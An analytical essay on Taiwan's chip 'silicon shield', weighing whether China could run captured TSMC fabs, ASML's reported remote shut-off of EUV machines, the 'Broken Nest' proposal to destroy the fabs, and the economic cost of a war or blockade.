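Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book and President Tsai Ing-wen used in 2021. The idea is that China would not attack Taiwan, and the US would defend it, because both need its chips.

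China would now lose less if TSMC's best fabs stopped working than it would have when people first made this argument. The Straits Times reported that under the new US rules, Chinese chip designers will mostly have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Each new restriction makes it harder for China to build AI chips, but also gives it less to lose from a shutdown.

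The US still badly needs Taiwan's fabs, but American writers disagree about what follows. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that this dependence could become a trap for the US. Others worry that Americans will lose interest in defending Taiwan once Arizona can make the same chips. Both views assume that chips strongly influence whether the US would fight, which nobody can test in advance.

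Chips could give China a reason to attack. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that China might act to deprive its main competitor of the latest chips, even if it knew it could not use the fabs. That motive grows stronger as AI becomes more important to military power and as China loses its own access to TSMC.

China had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so chips are unlikely to be its main reason either for invading or for holding back. The absence of an invasion is weak evidence that chips deter one, since China did not invade before the chips mattered either. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a Taiwanese government strategy that relies on swarms of drones as well as chips.

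*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) considers the idea that a Dutch lithography machine might deter a war over Taiwan. Such deterrence would work only if China wanted the fabs for their output and believed it could not run them without ASML.

### What a captured fab would need

Suppose Chinese troops took TSMC's main fabs with little damage. The new managers would have the buildings, the machines and whatever was in the storerooms. They would lack most of the following:

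| Need | Where it comes from now | What an occupier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Mostly Taiwan | Pay or force those who stayed to work |
| EUV parts and service | ASML and its suppliers | Strip some machines to repair others |
| Other machines and software updates | Mainly the US, Japan and the Netherlands | Use Chinese substitutes on older lines |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and blank wafers | Largely Japan | Use up the stocks, then try Chinese products |
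| Electricity | Power plants that burn mostly imported fuel | Repair the grid and ship in fuel |
| Chip designs | Nvidia, Apple, AMD and other customers | Reuse the masks already in the fab |
| HBM | Mainly South Korea | Use stocks or Chinese memory |
| Buyers | Mostly American companies | Sell to Chinese companies |

**Engineers** may be the hardest to replace. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan, and much of what they know about minimizing faulty chips isn't written down. Some would probably stay because they have homes and families there, and Chinese chipmakers have long used high salaries to recruit Taiwanese engineers. But a few small errors can ruin a wafer, and forced workers can make them without anyone being able to prove they were deliberate.

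**Electricity** could fail first. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's power, and more than 40% of the island's electricity comes from imported gas. According to the 2024 slides, the required gas reserve is eight days' supply, rising to 14 in 2027. The fabs have generators, but these mainly protect people and equipment and can't sustain normal production for long.

Even short interruptions are costly. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had its full staff and could call on all its suppliers. It had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours, but still lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million). In August 2018, a computer virus that arrived with the software for a new machine disrupted several fabs for up to three days.

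**Designs** would be less of a problem at first. TSMC makes its own masks, so an occupier could find complete sets for Nvidia's current processors and keep making the chips without Nvidia's permission. But it would need HBM to turn them into accelerators, and it could not get Nvidia's next design. Huawei designed chips for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes until 2020, so China has some old designs that might suit the captured lines.

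### How quickly would output fall?

*Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post, quotes unnamed people as saying that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how quickly, in weeks or months. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would make the company's factories "non-operable".

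Both statements came from people with a reason to discourage an invasion, but what is known about fabs supports them. A rough reckoning gives three cases:

- If the power fails or the machines shut down, output stops the same day and many unfinished wafers are lost.
- If the power stays on but most engineers leave, the fab might finish some wafers that are already near the end of the process, and few after that.
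- If the power, machines and staff all survive, advanced production might continue for weeks or a few months, until critical spare parts or chemicals run out.

Older production lines could last much longer. They don't use EUV, and Chinese companies such as YMTC have experience running non-EUV machines under sanctions. A captured TSMC fab that makes 28-nanometre chips might therefore become useful to China within a year or two, though China already makes such chips.

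China could also study the machines it captured. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, though the prototype had not yet made working chips. Dozens of complete machines from TSMC could speed up that work, even if none of them ran again. That benefit would come years later and would not supply chips for the war.

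If an invader's defence ministry wanted 100,000 accelerators, its best chance would be to seize finished stock. A week of Nvidia's output waiting in Taiwanese warehouses and server plants would be enough, though Nvidia would have strong reason to fly it out if it saw an invasion coming. Whatever remained would probably be worth more to the invader than anything it could make in the fabs that year.

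### Can ASML switch the machines off?

According to the Bloomberg report, ASML can remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC. When the Dutch government asked about the threat of an invasion, ASML reassured officials that it could do this. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

The machines need regular servicing and software updates, and ASML can reportedly force a shutdown as part of that service. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself under a joint contract and can access the systems of its own machines. The report does not explain whether TSMC could trigger the shutdown alone, whether an occupier could reverse it, or whether the command would work if Taiwan's communications were down.

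Bloomberg's sources described a shut-off, which might leave a machine intact, so the word "self-destruct" in the Tom's Hardware headline overstates the evidence. The sources mentioned only EUV machines, so most of the equipment in a fab could still run. But TSMC can't make its most advanced chips without EUV, and ASML could achieve much the same result more slowly by withholding parts.

A remote shut-off therefore adds speed and certainty. It also gives the Dutch company ASML, and in practice the Dutch government, some influence over Taiwan's most important factories. TSMC could worry that ASML would use the shut-off in a peacetime dispute, though ASML would damage its own business by using it against its largest EUV customer.

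### The proposal to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris (2021), two American scholars, argued in *Broken Nest* that the US could no longer rely on the threat of war to prevent an invasion. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the US and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They wanted to make the loss of the fabs certain if China invaded.

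They therefore proposed to deter China through the cost of victory. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. The parts of the plan that concern chips were:

- Taiwan and the US would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, so that China could not hope for a last-minute change of mind.
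- The US and its allies would prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge.
- Taiwan would plan missile strikes on chip fabs in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai.
- The US, South Korea and others would prepare to cut off chip exports to China.

McKinney and Harris compared this to Sweden's threat in the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. They did not think any single punishment would be enough, and they combined the threats with promises that the US would not support Taiwanese independence. They also admitted that they were accepting China's ability to conquer Taiwan and that Taiwanese people would find the plan unappealing.

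Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that this was unnecessary because an occupier could not run the company without foreign equipment. In 2023, after an American congressman raised the possibility of blowing up the fabs, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

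The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defence during the war, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its missiles. The article argues instead for a chip embargo on China, which would deny China the chips and leave the fabs standing. It adds that destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China. McKinney and Harris reply that refusing even to consider such a sacrifice would make Taiwan look unwilling to take risks for its own defence.

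The missile argument seems overstated, since most weapons use older chips and Taiwan could stockpile them. The objection about who would suffer is harder to answer and has grown stronger since 2021. McKinney and Harris called TSMC China's most important supplier. US rules have since cut Chinese companies off from most of its advanced production, so destroying its advanced fabs would now hurt Nvidia and its American customers much more directly than it would hurt Huawei.

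The threat is also hard to believe, because once China had landed, Taiwan's leaders would have to destroy the country's most valuable industry just when they most needed something to bargain with. An automatic mechanism would remove that choice, but a false alarm could then cause an economic disaster in peacetime. Evacuating the engineers would be hard to time. If China really could win in 14 hours, few would get out in time, and if they left earlier, production would suffer and people might panic.

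Chen's argument makes the plan look largely unnecessary. Explosives add little deterrence if China already believes that it can't run the fabs, and if it believes otherwise, publicising the fabs' dependence on foreign parts would be an easier way to change its mind.

### Gaining chips and denying them

An invader that wanted to produce chips would need power, engineers, machines, chemicals, packaging and memory all at the same time, but it could deny chips to a rival by cutting off any one of them. A blockade that kept out natural gas could shut the fabs within weeks, without a landing in Taiwan.

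A single power failure that ruined all the unfinished wafers would cut off the supply of new dies for about three months, even if power returned quickly. If the packaging lines were damaged too, dies made in Arizona could also be left unpackaged. TechSpot notes that the first wafer TSMC made for Nvidia there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

The US would lose most of its new AI chips this way. China would keep Huawei's designs and SMIC's fabs, which produce fewer and weaker accelerators but don't depend on TSMC's fabs. A Chinese government that cared mainly about its position relative to the US might therefore see an advantage in destroying fabs it could never use.

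Hendrycks and colleagues offer a reason why a state might take such a risk. They expect a country that sees a rival nearing dominance in AI to try to sabotage the rival's projects, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They discuss fabs mainly as a supply risk and recommend making more chips at home. But their reasoning also applies to Taiwan, where a few sites make chips for almost every large American AI project.

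Denial would stop the growth of American computing power, but the accelerators already in data centres would keep working for years. If the US was already close to a decisive lead, cutting off new chips might come too late to prevent it.

### What it would cost

An attack on Taiwan would also damage China's economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output. In the first year, it expected output to fall by about 40% in Taiwan, 17% in China and 7% in the US. It estimated that a blockade without a wider war would cost the world about 5% of annual output. On these figures, China might gain ground in AI chips and still lose a larger share of its output than the US.

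According to TechSpot, a 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, forecast that US output would drop by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. That would be more than $3 trillion a year at today's prices. The association stood to benefit from a large figure because its members were seeking subsidies for American fabs. The gap between this forecast and the 7% estimate also shows how much such estimates depend on how easily companies could find other chips or do without them.

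Both estimates are probably too low for AI, because the economists made them when data centres were a much smaller part of the US economy than in 2026. Spending on data centres helped drive US growth that year, and most of that spending would have to stop if the accelerators did not arrive.
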